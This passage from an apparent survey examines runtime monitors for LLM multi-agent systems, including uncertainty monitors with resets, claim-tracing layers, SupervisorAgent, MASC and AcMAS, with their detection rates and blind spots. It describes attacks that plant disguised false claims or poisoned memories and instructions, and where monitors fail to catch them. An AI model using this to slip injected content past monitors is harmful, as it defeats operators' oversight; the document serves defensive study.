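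The symmetric game is the closest test of premature action because any detective can end it at any time. Nearly all failures with every model were wrong accusations. One monitored reset reduced wrong accusations from 38% to 33% of games for Qwen, from 37% to 32% for Llama and from 33% to 29% for GPT-4o.

But random resets helped in this game too. The monitor beat them by only about 2 points for Qwen and 3 to 4 points for the other two models. These differences all favor the monitor, but none exceeds one and a half standard errors. The monitor probably prevents some premature accusations, but its effect is much smaller than the headline numbers suggest.

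### What set off the alarms

To see what the monitor was reacting to, Barbi and colleagues read 50 turns on which it had raised an alarm in Llama's asymmetric games:

| What the researchers found | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Hallucination: an agent had shared incorrect information | 24 (48%) |
| Collapse: an agent kept asking about the same suspect although it had the answer | 8 (16%) |
| Role loss: an agent had lost track of its role in the game | 4 (8%) |
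| Recall failure: Accuser had forgotten something important that Intel told it | 2 (4%) |
| No visible problem | 12 (24%) |

Collapse can obviously make a game run out of turns, so the monitor does seem to catch some of the stuck games for good reasons. The 48% figure for hallucinations is harder to interpret without a comparison. If Intel makes a false statement in half of all games, a monitor that went off at random would often do so after a false statement. Reading 50 turns without an alarm would have shown how much more common hallucinations were before the alarms.

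In one published example of hallucination, Intel contradicts its own list about suspect 3's mood. After Intel's false answer, Accuser wrote that suspect 3 matched most of the description but wasn't sad, so it would look for somebody else with blue eyes, circular glasses, long hair, a brown hat and a sad mood. No such suspect existed, and only six turns were left. Restarting the conversation makes sense because Accuser was reasoning correctly from what it had read, and rereading the same channel would lead it to the same hopeless search.

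The example also suggests how a monitor can detect a false claim without checking any facts. The claim leaves Accuser with information that fits no suspect. Accuser then has no good reason to prefer one number over another, so its probabilities may spread out, and the monitor reacts to that uncertainty. If the false answer had pointed clearly to another suspect, Accuser might have named that suspect with confidence, and the monitor would have had little uncertainty to detect.

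In games that ran without intervention, the monitor missed roughly half of all failures. Barbi and colleagues found that 20% of these games failed without an alarm, and 38% to 46% failed overall, depending on the model.

Alarms also went off in games that the agents won, mostly in the early turns. The researchers think the agents had made a mistake and then recovered. This is plausible, since an early mistake leaves time for further questions. An early alarm is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a late one, which is a legitimate reason to include the turn number in the formula.

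### Restarting a discussion about fish

In GovSim, the remaining fish double each round, but a reset can't return fish that the agents have already caught. The monitor therefore takes the agents back only to the start of their last discussion. They talk again, without knowing about the reset and without any conclusions they drew after the first discussion. The monitor can do this only once per game.

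Barbi and colleagues count a game as survived if the stock stays above a minimum of 5 for all twelve rounds. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the survival rate was 35% without resets and 55% with them, which is the 20-point gain given in the paper's abstract. That gain amounts to 11 surviving games out of 20 instead of 7. The 95% confidence intervals, about 15% to 55% and about 33% to 77%, overlap widely. If resets had no effect, two sets of 20 games would still differ by four or more survivals about a quarter of the time.

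Qwen's lakes also lasted 1.2 rounds longer on average. Fishing efficiency, which compares the total catch with a target, stayed at about 49%. The target is half the original stock per round, the most the agents can take while letting the lake refill completely. With 100 tons at the start, this is 50 tons a round, or 600 tons over the game.

GPT-4o's agents kept the lake from collapsing in every game, with or without resets. With resets, their efficiency rose from 69% to 76%, or from about 415 to 456 tons in a game that starts with 100. The confidence intervals overlap here too. The increase isn't evidence that the monitor can prevent a collapse, because none occurred without it.

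Barbi and colleagues left out two other models because both had done very badly in earlier GovSim experiments. The monitor would have had almost no examples of survival to learn from, and resets would have achieved little because the restarted groups would nearly always have failed too.

Encouragingly, nearly all the test games began with more fish than any training game, so the monitor had to judge discussions about unfamiliar amounts. Resetting only the conversation is a more realistic intervention than restarting the whole game, since real agents usually leave some effects behind. It would take many more games to find out whether resetting the conversation works.

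### Errors that come with confidence

An uncertainty monitor works best when an agent has too little information and its probabilities reflect this. In the symmetric game, a detective who knows only three facts usually has several suspects left. If the model spreads its probability over all of them, its entropy will be high. As the other detectives post their facts, the entropy should fall, and an accusation becomes safer at about the same rate.

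The detective that misreads suspect 11's pink shirt as green, by contrast, concludes that suspect 11 fits all the facts, so it may write "11" with a probability of 99%. The entropy would be about as low as for a correct accusation. Lowering the threshold for doubt wouldn't help much, because the monitor would then also stop agents that have good reason to be confident.

Token probabilities can also mix several kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain because two suspects fit, because it doesn't understand the task, or because it could phrase the same thought in different ways. Semantic entropy addresses the last kind by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, so that "suspect 4" and "the fourth suspect" count as the same answer. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses ordinary token entropy, which it notes does not group answers by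 meaning. This avoids generating extra samples, but differences in wording still affect the uncertainty score.

Another common measure uses the probability of the entire message. *UMAS* (2026), which concerns uncertainty in whole multi-agent systems, defines it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, each given the ones before it. This score depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 10-token message has a probability of about 90%, and a 100-token message about 37%. Barbi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using only the numbers that matter for the decision. Length still affects their monitor somewhat, because an agent that mentions more suspects has more chances to produce a high maximum.

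### Measuring the uncertainty of a group

Barbi and colleagues' monitor measures one agent's uncertainty at a time. This works in the detective game partly because every agent reads the same channel, so one agent's bad message can make another uncertain. This may not happen in a workflow where an orchestrator only relays an answer. Emde and colleagues found that the two agents' uncertainties are only weakly correlated, which suggests that uncertainty often doesn't carry over from one agent to the other.

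Several research groups have tried to measure the uncertainty of a multi-agent system as a whole. *Every Response Counts* (2026) argues that this uncertainty comes from how the agents communicate, depend on each other's roles and reach a consensus, and can't be reduced to one agent's isolated error. Its method, MATU, combines signals from individual responses and entire runs in a multidimensional table, then uses tensor decomposition to break the table down into a smaller number of patterns.

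A monitor can't detect a disagreement between confident agents from a single agent's entropy. Suppose one detective is 98% sure of suspect 4, another is 98% sure of suspect 11, and each gives the other suspect the remaining 2%. Each has an entropy of only 0.10. A monitor that checks them separately would let either one accuse, although at least one of them must be wrong.

*CoE* (2026) proposes a measure called collaborative entropy that covers this case. For *K* models it adds two terms:

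*U* = (1/*K*) Σ SE*ᵢ* + Σ *wᵢ* D(*pᵢ* ‖ *p̄*)

The first term is the average semantic entropy (SE) of the individual models. The second measures how far each model's distribution *pᵢ* over the possible answers is from the group's average distribution *p̄*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *wᵢ* is model *i*'s weight.

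For the two detectives, the average distribution is 50% for each suspect. With equal weights, the first term is 0.10 and the second is 0.60, so the total is 0.69. This is the entropy of a coin toss, which reasonably describes what the group knows. If both detectives were 98% sure of suspect 4, the second term would be zero and the total would be 0.10.

In a real system, the monitor would first have to collect each detective's view, since only one detective acts at a time. It could query them all privately before an accusation goes through, but this would require extra model calls. Collaborative entropy would still be low if all the detectives had made the same mistake.

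*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* estimates an agent's risk of error from both its own uncertainty and the influence of other agents. The first stage resembles Barbi and colleagues' monitor. It learns to predict the risk from one measure of the agent's uncertainty, which can be its stated confidence, the probability of its message or its token entropy. The second stage feeds this risk into a model of how errors spread through the interactions between agents. In principle, a confident agent could still get a high risk score because it relied on a doubtful message.

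These methods belong to a young field. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research has traditionally measured the uncertainty of one answer to one question, whereas an agent has many exchanges with its users and its environment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the methods for single answers as mature and well tested, and the work on agents as growing fast but scattered. A good measure of a system's final uncertainty isn't necessarily a useful warning, because a warning has to come before the harmful action, and somebody still has to show that acting on it improves the result.

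### What the method needs

This method requires token probabilities, which people who run an open model themselves can read directly. A company that sells access to its model may provide probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all. In either case, one can sample the agent's next action several times and count how often it names each suspect, but this multiplies the computation each turn takes. Asking the agent how sure it is would take less computation, but its stated confidence may differ from what its probabilities imply.

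The monitor also needs labeled examples of failure, which are easy to get in a game because the program stores the culprit's identity. Barbi and colleagues report that 180 games with GPT-4o cost about $30, so the 300 games for training and validation would have cost about $50. In GovSim, a single game with GPT-4o cost about $8 and took one to two hours.

Outside of games, every labelled failure may be a job that went wrong for a real customer, and somebody has to check the result to identify the failure. Barbi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training the monitor gradually while the system is in use, to learn from as few failures as possible. This would differ considerably from their experiments, where the monitor starts with data from hundreds of finished games. During the first weeks, it would have little data for distinguishing correct alarms from false ones.

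Resets also make games longer. Averaged over the models, games with one reset took 1.6 times as many turns in the asymmetric version and 1.4 times as many in the symmetric one. With two resets, the factors were 1.9 and 1.6. Barbi and colleagues point out that a majority vote would need at least three complete games. A vote also comes too late if one of the attempts has already taken an irreversible action, while their monitor acts before the agent does.

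All the models in these experiments date from 2024. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, and may be more or less confident when they do. Even models from the same year differed widely. GPT-4o's agents lost by accusing the wrong suspect, while Qwen's and Llama's more often failed to accuse anyone in time, and the best monitor for each model used different measures. Applying the method to a current model would require collecting new games, refitting the monitor and examining how that model's groups lose.

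## Checking messages and behaviour for signs of error

An uncertainty monitor has almost nothing to detect when a detective agent misreads a shirt and then names the wrong suspect with 99% confidence. Other monitors ignore the agent's confidence. Some check the messages agents send each other, while others compare an agent's behaviour or internal activity with examples of normal work.

### Comparing what teammates are doing

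*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes failures in teams of simulated helicopter pilots. In one mission, a scout and two attackers had to fly to a certain point, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to register the point, so that attacker kept flying with the scout. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar failures, and the agents didn't notice any of them. Human observers usually noticed quickly, in this case because they could see that one attacker had landed and the other hadn't.

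Their monitor makes the same comparison automatically. It uses a hand-written library of plans to list every plan that could explain the agents' observed movements. If the agents seem to be following different team plans, it raises an alarm and looks for a difference in beliefs that would explain the mismatch. Here, the difference must be that the attacker on the ground believes the team has reached the point and the one in the air does not. The attacker in the air can then adopt the missing belief or discuss it with its teammate.

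Observations are often ambiguous. For example, a helicopter on the ground may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order to halt. A monitor that assumes the agents agree whenever their movements allow it never raises a false alarm but misses some failures. One that assumes they disagree whenever possible catches every failure but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe show that a single central monitor can guarantee either no false alarms or no missed failures, but not both. When teammates monitor each other, each one knows its own plan for certain, and a simpler procedure that watches only a few key agents can guarantee both.

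The guarantees cover only disagreements within the team. In one variation of the mission, the scout never found the enemy, so all three agents kept waiting. Because they agreed with each other, the monitor had no reason to raise an alarm. The factory agents would also pass such a check, since they all believed in a three-week lead time.

In the detective game, a premature accusation is a kind of disagreement, because one agent has moved on to ending the game while the others are still sharing facts. But a detective that has correctly worked out the answer also moves on before the others. Comparing the agents therefore shows that they are doing different things, but not which of them is right.

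### Comparing two agents' reasoning

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, compare the reasoning of two language models. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 each answer a multiple-choice question and write down their reasons, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The distance between them is

*d* = 1 − sim(*r*₁, *r*₂)

where sim measures similarity in meaning from 0 to 1. A large distance suggests that the models rely on different evidence or assumptions. Each model then reads the other's reasoning and revises its answer, and a third model, Llama 3.2, makes an independent final choice.

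On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 60% to 93%. The exchange corrected 20 of its wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. But Gemma-2 had scored 88% by itself, so using the better model alone would have given most of this improvement. On networking questions, Phi-3 improved from 84% to 92%, while Gemma-2 fell from 91% to 90%.

These results are about revising answers and don't include a detection or false-alarm rate for the distance, so we don't know whether a large distance is a good sign of error. A small distance doesn't rule out error either, because two models that share a false premise may give very similar reasons.

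### Following one false claim through a group

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads. They represent the group as a dependency graph, with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* if *i* reads what *j* writes. An agent has adopted the claim if it states the claim or relies on it. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted it by round *t*. The model updates this probability each round:

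*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over all the agents that *i* reads. *β* is the chance that a reader adopts the claim from one message by an agent that has already adopted it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim after adopting it. With *β* = 0.3, an agent that reads one message from each of two agents that have adopted the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

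While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and each round multiplies the claim's spread by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). This gives the early-risk criterion, under which the claim tends to spread if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

*A* is the table of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), measures how strongly the connections can amplify something that circulates through them. The spectral radius is 3 for four agents that all read each other and about 1.7 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with three workers. For one fully connected group, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* = 0.26 and *δ* = 0.10. With *ρ*(*A*) = 3, the claim's spread would at first grow by a factor of (1 − 0.10) + 0.26 × 3 = 1.68 per round.

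The criterion fails for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, however easily the agents believe each other. But an error can still spread if each agent passes it to the next. When Xie and colleagues tested a five-agent chain, the planted item reached 92% of the agents. They describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor. For sequential workflows, it is unsuitable even as a rough safety check.

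The model otherwise fits the average curves closely, but the test was easy. In the main calibration, the researchers planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the codeword. Copying a codeword is much simpler than accepting a false belief. They also fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve. The fit was looser on logs of more realistic injected claims, with an average squared error of 0.029, compared with 0.005 or less for the codewords.

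### Three weaknesses

Xie and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in six popular software frameworks for building agent groups. To demonstrate the first, which they call cascade amplification, they placed a plausible but outdated notice in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. Every agent eventually adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several groups included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. However, a model has good reason to trust its own instructions, so an accidental mistake in an ordinary message might spread less easily.

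The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the group's topology. In CrewAI, a false claim that started with the manager reached an infection rate of 100%, compared with 16% when it started with a worker. In LangGraph, the figures were 100% and 10%. Both frameworks route messages through a central agent, so a worker's error has to get past that agent before the other agents read it. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a false shared source does far more damage than a false input to one agent.

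The last weakness is consensus inertia. Agents build plans and code on a false claim, so correcting it later means revising more work. Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds of contaminated messages had accumulated before a correction. The average was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This increase mostly reflects the longer wait, which allows more contaminated messages. The measure doesn't show whether agents also resist late corrections more strongly.

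### Tracing each claim to its origin

Xie and colleagues put a layer of software between the agents to stop false claims. The layer intercepts each message, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits it into single claims. A record called the lineage graph stores where each claim came from, which other claims support or contradict it, and whether it is confirmed.

A small language-comparison model then checks every new claim against the confirmed ones. If a confirmed claim implies the new one, the layer labels it green and lets it through. If a confirmed claim contradicts it, the label is red. Everything else is yellow, and the operator chooses how to treat it:

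- In Speed mode, the layer passes yellow claims on with a note that they are uncertain.
- In Balanced mode, it verifies yellow claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide.
- In Strict mode, it verifies all of them, using GPT-4o-mini and a prepared knowledge base.

If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the red claim and passes on the rest of the message.

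Suppose the layer has confirmed Intel's list of happy suspects, which leaves out suspect 3. The layer should return Intel's later answer that suspect 3 isn't sad, because it contradicts the list. In the factory, the lineage graph could show that the lead time in all three reports came from a single reading of a smudged digit, but checking the digit would still require access to the contract.

The researchers injected one false claim into each test run, either plainly or in one of two disguises that made it seem legitimate. They used three frameworks and compared the layer with three other defences. In self-review, each agent checks its own output before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand over to another.

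The middle columns below are averages over the published results for disguised claims. The costs also include runs with plain claims.

| Defence | Disguised claim kept out of the result | Usable result without the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Self-review | 6% | 6% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 69% | 1% | 19,900 | 99 |
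| Control-flow guard | 68% | 2% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Layer, Speed | 86% | 84% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Layer, Balanced | 90% | 89% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Layer, Strict | 93% | 91% | 57,600 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out by preventing the group from finishing its task. Xie and colleagues' layer removes individual claims and lets the rest of the work continue, which is a large practical advantage. However, its success varied between frameworks, and in LangGraph its Speed mode stopped only 58% of the claims in one of the disguises.

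The success rate of at least 89% in the paper's abstract is an average across disguised and plain claims. Agents rejected most plain claims without help, and only about 10% of undefended runs in these three frameworks carried one through to the final result. In LangGraph the figure was about 7%, and the layer made no clear difference there. Accidental mistakes may be harder to spot than plain claims, because an agent's own message usually fits its context, but they aren't deliberately disguised either. Neither kind of injected claim is therefore a close substitute for them.

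Blocking messages was essential. When the researchers kept detection but stopped blocking messages, only 3% of runs stayed free of the claim, about the same as with no defence. These runs still used about 35,000 tokens each, compared with 7,400 for an undefended run.

The layer can miss a false claim that contradicts nothing in its records, especially in Speed mode. If it wrongly confirms a claim, it will then use that claim to reject correct ones. Xie and colleagues tested the small comparison model on statements that people had labelled. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 statements, in which the model wrongly approved one of 44 unsupported statements and recognised four of eight supported ones. The model was cautious on this set, but the set is very small. Every run in the main comparison contained an injected claim, so the results don't show how often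 the layer would delay correct messages in an ordinary run.

### Supervising exchanges with tools and memory

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) introduces SupervisorAgent, which intervenes only when simple rules, applied without a language model, detect a likely problem. It monitors exchanges between agents, between an agent and a tool, and between an agent and its memory. The rules flag explicit errors (such as a failed tool call), inefficient repetition (such as paging through a long website), and overly long outputs.

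When a rule applies, a language model receives the overall task, the agent's task and a summary of the agent's recent steps. If the problem seems to be inefficiency, the model also receives information on what the other agents have done. It can approve the behaviour, add a hint, replace the output with a corrected version, or have another agent verify something. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* describes approval as important for tasks where repetition is the best approach.

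The main test used GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, tools and reasoning. Supervision reduced the average number of tokens per task by 30%, from about 528,000 to 371,000, and accuracy stayed at 50.9%. The percentages imply that the supervised system solved two fewer medium-difficulty tasks and two more of the hardest ones. The supervisor used about 15% as many tokens as the entire unsupervised system, but it saved more than it used.

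These runs contained ordinary mistakes, which is a strength of the test. The test measured cost and success, but not how often the rules caught an error or interrupted good work. The monitor seems best suited to agents that repeat themselves or don't stop when they should, which are common failures in the MAST collection. An agent that makes a short, confident accusation produces no error message, repetition or long output, so none of the rules would apply.

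### Predicting an agent's next step

*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASC, a method that looks for steps that don't fit what came before. MASC converts the task and each previous step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses these vectors to predict the vector of the next step. Shen and colleagues train only small components around the model, not the model itself.

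MASC also learns a prototype, *p*, which represents the centre of normal steps. Once the agent has acted, MASC compares the predicted vector *x̂* with the actual vector *x* and calculates an anomaly score:

*s* = *α* ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + *β* (1 − cos(*x̂*, *p*))

The weights *α* and *β* determine how much each term counts. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in Xie and colleagues' model.) The left term is large if the agent did something unexpected. The right term is large if the prediction is far from the centre of normal behaviour. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate correction agent rewrites the step before the other agents read it.

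The history matters because a wrong step often looks normal by itself. In the CaptainAgent runs of Who&When, the average normal step and the average wrong step were only 0.25 apart, while normal steps differed from each other by 1.45. Early in a run there is little history to use, so Shen and colleagues added the prototype. But the prediction *x̂* depends only on earlier steps, so the prototype term has the same value whatever the agent does next. The term can show that a run has taken an unusual course, but it can't be used to distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

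Shen and colleagues tested MASC on the recorded failures in Who&When. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is chance. Without access to the correct answers, MASC reached 78% on the Magentic-One runs and 76% on the CaptainAgent runs. The best competing classifiers reached 73% and 67%. GPT-4o-mini reached at most about 52% when asked to find the errors.

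With an AUROC of 76%, the scores of normal and wrong steps still overlap a lot. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the wrong steps also flags about 16% of the normal ones. In a run of 50 steps with one mistake, that would be about eight false alarms. MASC identified the exact step that annotators had blamed in only 21% to 22% of cases. The newest language models identify it more accurately, but only after the run has ended.

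The method supposedly needs only examples of normal work, so nobody has to label individual mistakes. But Shen and colleagues trained it on 20% of the Who&When runs, and every run in that collection failed. Unless someone identified the wrong steps and removed them, the model would learn from some of them as if they were normal.

MASC was also tested live in four kinds of agent group, on six sets of questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on average. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it rose by 2.5 points, while corrections guided by step-by-step prompting of GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.9 points. The prompted detector had done no better than chance on Who&When, so the comparison suggests that the timing of MASC's corrections mattered. The gains are small, and models stronger than the GPT-4o-mini used for these agents may leave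 fewer mistakes to correct.

### Reading a model's internal states

A monitor can also look inside the model. While a language model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use these to detect agents that an attacker has manipulated. Their system, AcMAS, takes the activations of the final layer at the last word an agent writes, *h*, and compares them with the average from normal runs, *μ*:

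*D* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

If the distance *D* is greater than 0.12, AcMAS raises an alarm and has the agent write its response again while pushing the activations towards the normal average. The push grows with *D*, moving the activations halfway at 0.235 and replacing them with the average at 0.35 or more.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on attacks through the agents' prompts, tools and memories. It detected 92% to 95% of manipulated agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the others. They also tested G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks and uses the pattern of messages between agents. When the agents worked in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard detected about 80% of manipulated agents and wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of the others. When agents worked at their own pace, it detected about half of the manipulated agents and wrongly flagged almost as large a share of the others, which is close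 to guessing.

AcMAS took about 3 milliseconds to check each response and needed only 20 to 50 normal runs to calculate a good average. A correction added 185 milliseconds. After correction, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 85% to 91% without a defence. Groups also finished 98% of their tasks, compared with 83% when G-Safeguard removed suspicious agents. This completion rate counts any final output, right or wrong, but Xu and colleagues also report nearly full recovery of accuracy on the three sets of questions where they measured it.

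The activations at the last word reflect everything the agent has read and written so far. In these experiments, a manipulated agent has read something that a normal agent hasn't, such as a poisoned memory. AcMAS may therefore be detecting unusual input as much as bad reasoning. If an agent reasons badly about ordinary input, its activations may lie much closer to the average.

Research on ordinary errors gives some reason for caution about relying on a model's internal states to detect mistakes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from information in a model's output, then added its internal states. This raised AUROC (1 is a perfect score) by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The internal states did contain information about errors, but most of it was already available from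 the output.

Ordinary errors may be even harder to correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's internal states predict mistakes in its reasoning, but four ways of intervening on those states failed to fix them. Pushing activations towards normal may cancel the effect of a malicious instruction, but it can't supply missing information, such as the fact about the green shirt that one detective hasn't shared with another.

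AcMAS also needs the internal activations of every agent it monitors, so it is mainly suited to open models. Xu and colleagues found that it initially did worse on a new kind of task, and they had to collect 50 to 100 normal runs of that task to recalculate the average.

### How the monitors compare

| Monitor | Access to agents' internals | What it needs beforehand | Added cost | Detection and false alarms | Errors in the tests |
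|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminka and Tambe | No | Hand-written plans | Inferring the plans of the watched agents | Guarantees for disagreements only | Failures in simulated missions |
| Sakib and Das | No | A second model | Revised answers and a judge | No figures | Natural |
| Xie and colleagues | No | A knowledge base for verification | Roughly 3 to 8 times the tokens | 86–93% of disguised claims stopped; no false-alarm rate | Injected |
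| SupervisorAgent | No | Rules | 15% of the original tokens, but a net saving | No figures | Natural |
| MASC | No, but it runs its own open model | Examples of normal steps | One pass through an 8-billion-parameter model per step | AUROC of 76–78% | Natural, in recorded runs |
| AcMAS | Yes | 20–50 normal runs | About 3 milliseconds per response | 92–95% detected, 4–7% false alarms | Injected |

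The highest detection rates come from tests with injected errors. These errors are probably easier to detect because they add something foreign to the run, while a natural mistake comes from the same model, instructions and input as correct work. But no experiment here runs all the monitors on the same errors, so the results don't prove that these monitors would fail on natural ones.

Other detectors of natural errors show similarly modest gains. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* presents a detector that learns separate effects for messages from correct and incorrect senders. Tracking the risk over several steps raised AUROC by 0.03 in sequential systems.

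False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If one response in five is bad, about 83% of its alarms are correct. If one in fifty is bad, only about 28% are correct. Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40% of the agents in their standard tests, so a monitor that performs well in those tests could still raise mostly false alarms in a system that rarely goes wrong.

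After studying 95 natural failures, Wang and colleagues recommended controls that read the evidence an agent ignored, check the agent's beliefs against the environment, and settle the task description before work begins. Xie and colleagues' layer comes closest to these recommendations because it compares claims with evidence. MASC and AcMAS measure how unusual a step is, but in many of the failed runs the agents' bad decisions looked fairly ordinary.

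### Why premature action can look normal

Every game the detectives win ends with an accusation, so a monitor that learns from successful games will treat accusations as normal. A detective who guesses suspect 4 writes the same accusation as one who has enough facts to rule out everyone else.

The timing of an accusation gives a monitor some evidence of error. MASC might treat an accusation on the second turn as unusual, because most games last longer. But a monitor that relies on timing alone would also stop early accusations that are justified, and would let through a guess made at the usual time.

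If the accusation were checked as a claim, Xie and colleagues' layer would probably label "the culprit is suspect 4" yellow, since the confirmed facts neither prove nor contradict it. If verification couldn't settle the matter, the layer would pass the claim on with a note that it is uncertain, and the accusation would still end the game.

A monitor for premature action therefore has to judge an action before it takes effect. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) tries to do this with a graph of the agent's run so far. Over four benchmarks, its detector beat text-classification methods by more than 5% on average, while language models acting as judges consistently did poorly. But an action can also be wrong because of facts that never appeared in the run, which the graph can't supply.

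Experimenters could test for this directly by withholding a true fact instead of planting a false one. They could then compare accusations made with enough information to those made without it, including lucky guesses. In the detective game, a very simple monitor should do well on this test. It would count the suspects who fit both the facts in the channel and the accuser's own facts, and hold back the accusation if more than one remained. Most real tasks have no such list of possible answers, so somebody would have to write down in advance what an agent must know before it may act.

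## When intervention helps and when it does harm

An alarm is useful only if the intervention that follows improves the result. If a detective agent has correctly settled on suspect 4, a false alarm may make it reconsider and accuse suspect 11 instead. Any intervention that can correct a failing run can also make a successful one fail, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which happens more often.

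### When an intervention pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare an agent working alone with the same agent under a monitor that can intervene. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when it works alone. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that become successes with the monitor. The disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The monitor therefore gains *pr* of all tasks and loses (1 − *p*)*d*:

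change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* + *pd* > *d*, which gives the condition

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In one of their tests, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, and intervention raised its success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. With the same rates, an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks would lose about 29 points, because intervention would have many more successes to disrupt.

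Both rates depend partly on the monitor and partly on how the agent responds, so even an excellent monitor achieves little if the agent responds badly to being interrupted. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of good ones, and interrupting the flagged runs rescues 12% of the failing ones and ruins 56% of the good ones. If 40% of the agent's runs would fail without intervention, its success rate rises by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.56, or about one percentage point.

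### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, the critic, to predict at each step whether a run would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a step from a failing run above one from a successful run 94% of the time.

When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, one of two interventions followed. A rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A warning left the action in place but told the agent that the critic predicted failure and that it should reconsider. Testing each intervention with both the critic's original probabilities and recalibrated, less overconfident ones gave four versions.

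They tested three agents on HotpotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household robot tasks. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
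| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

(For GLM on GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues print a best change of −4.4, but their success rates imply −3.3.)

The best changes ranged from −30.0 to +2.8 points. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance. The 2.8-point gain is much less certain, because it is the best of four versions and has a p-value of 0.014. If that p-value is uncorrected, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four comparisons. The researchers treat the gain as directional evidence.

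### Why good predictions didn't help

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks steps, but not how often it raises an alarm. In one set of 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen answered 58 correctly when it worked alone. When the critic was added, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the tasks. Qwen had failed only 42 tasks alone, so the critic must have intervened at least three times on at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen had answered correctly.

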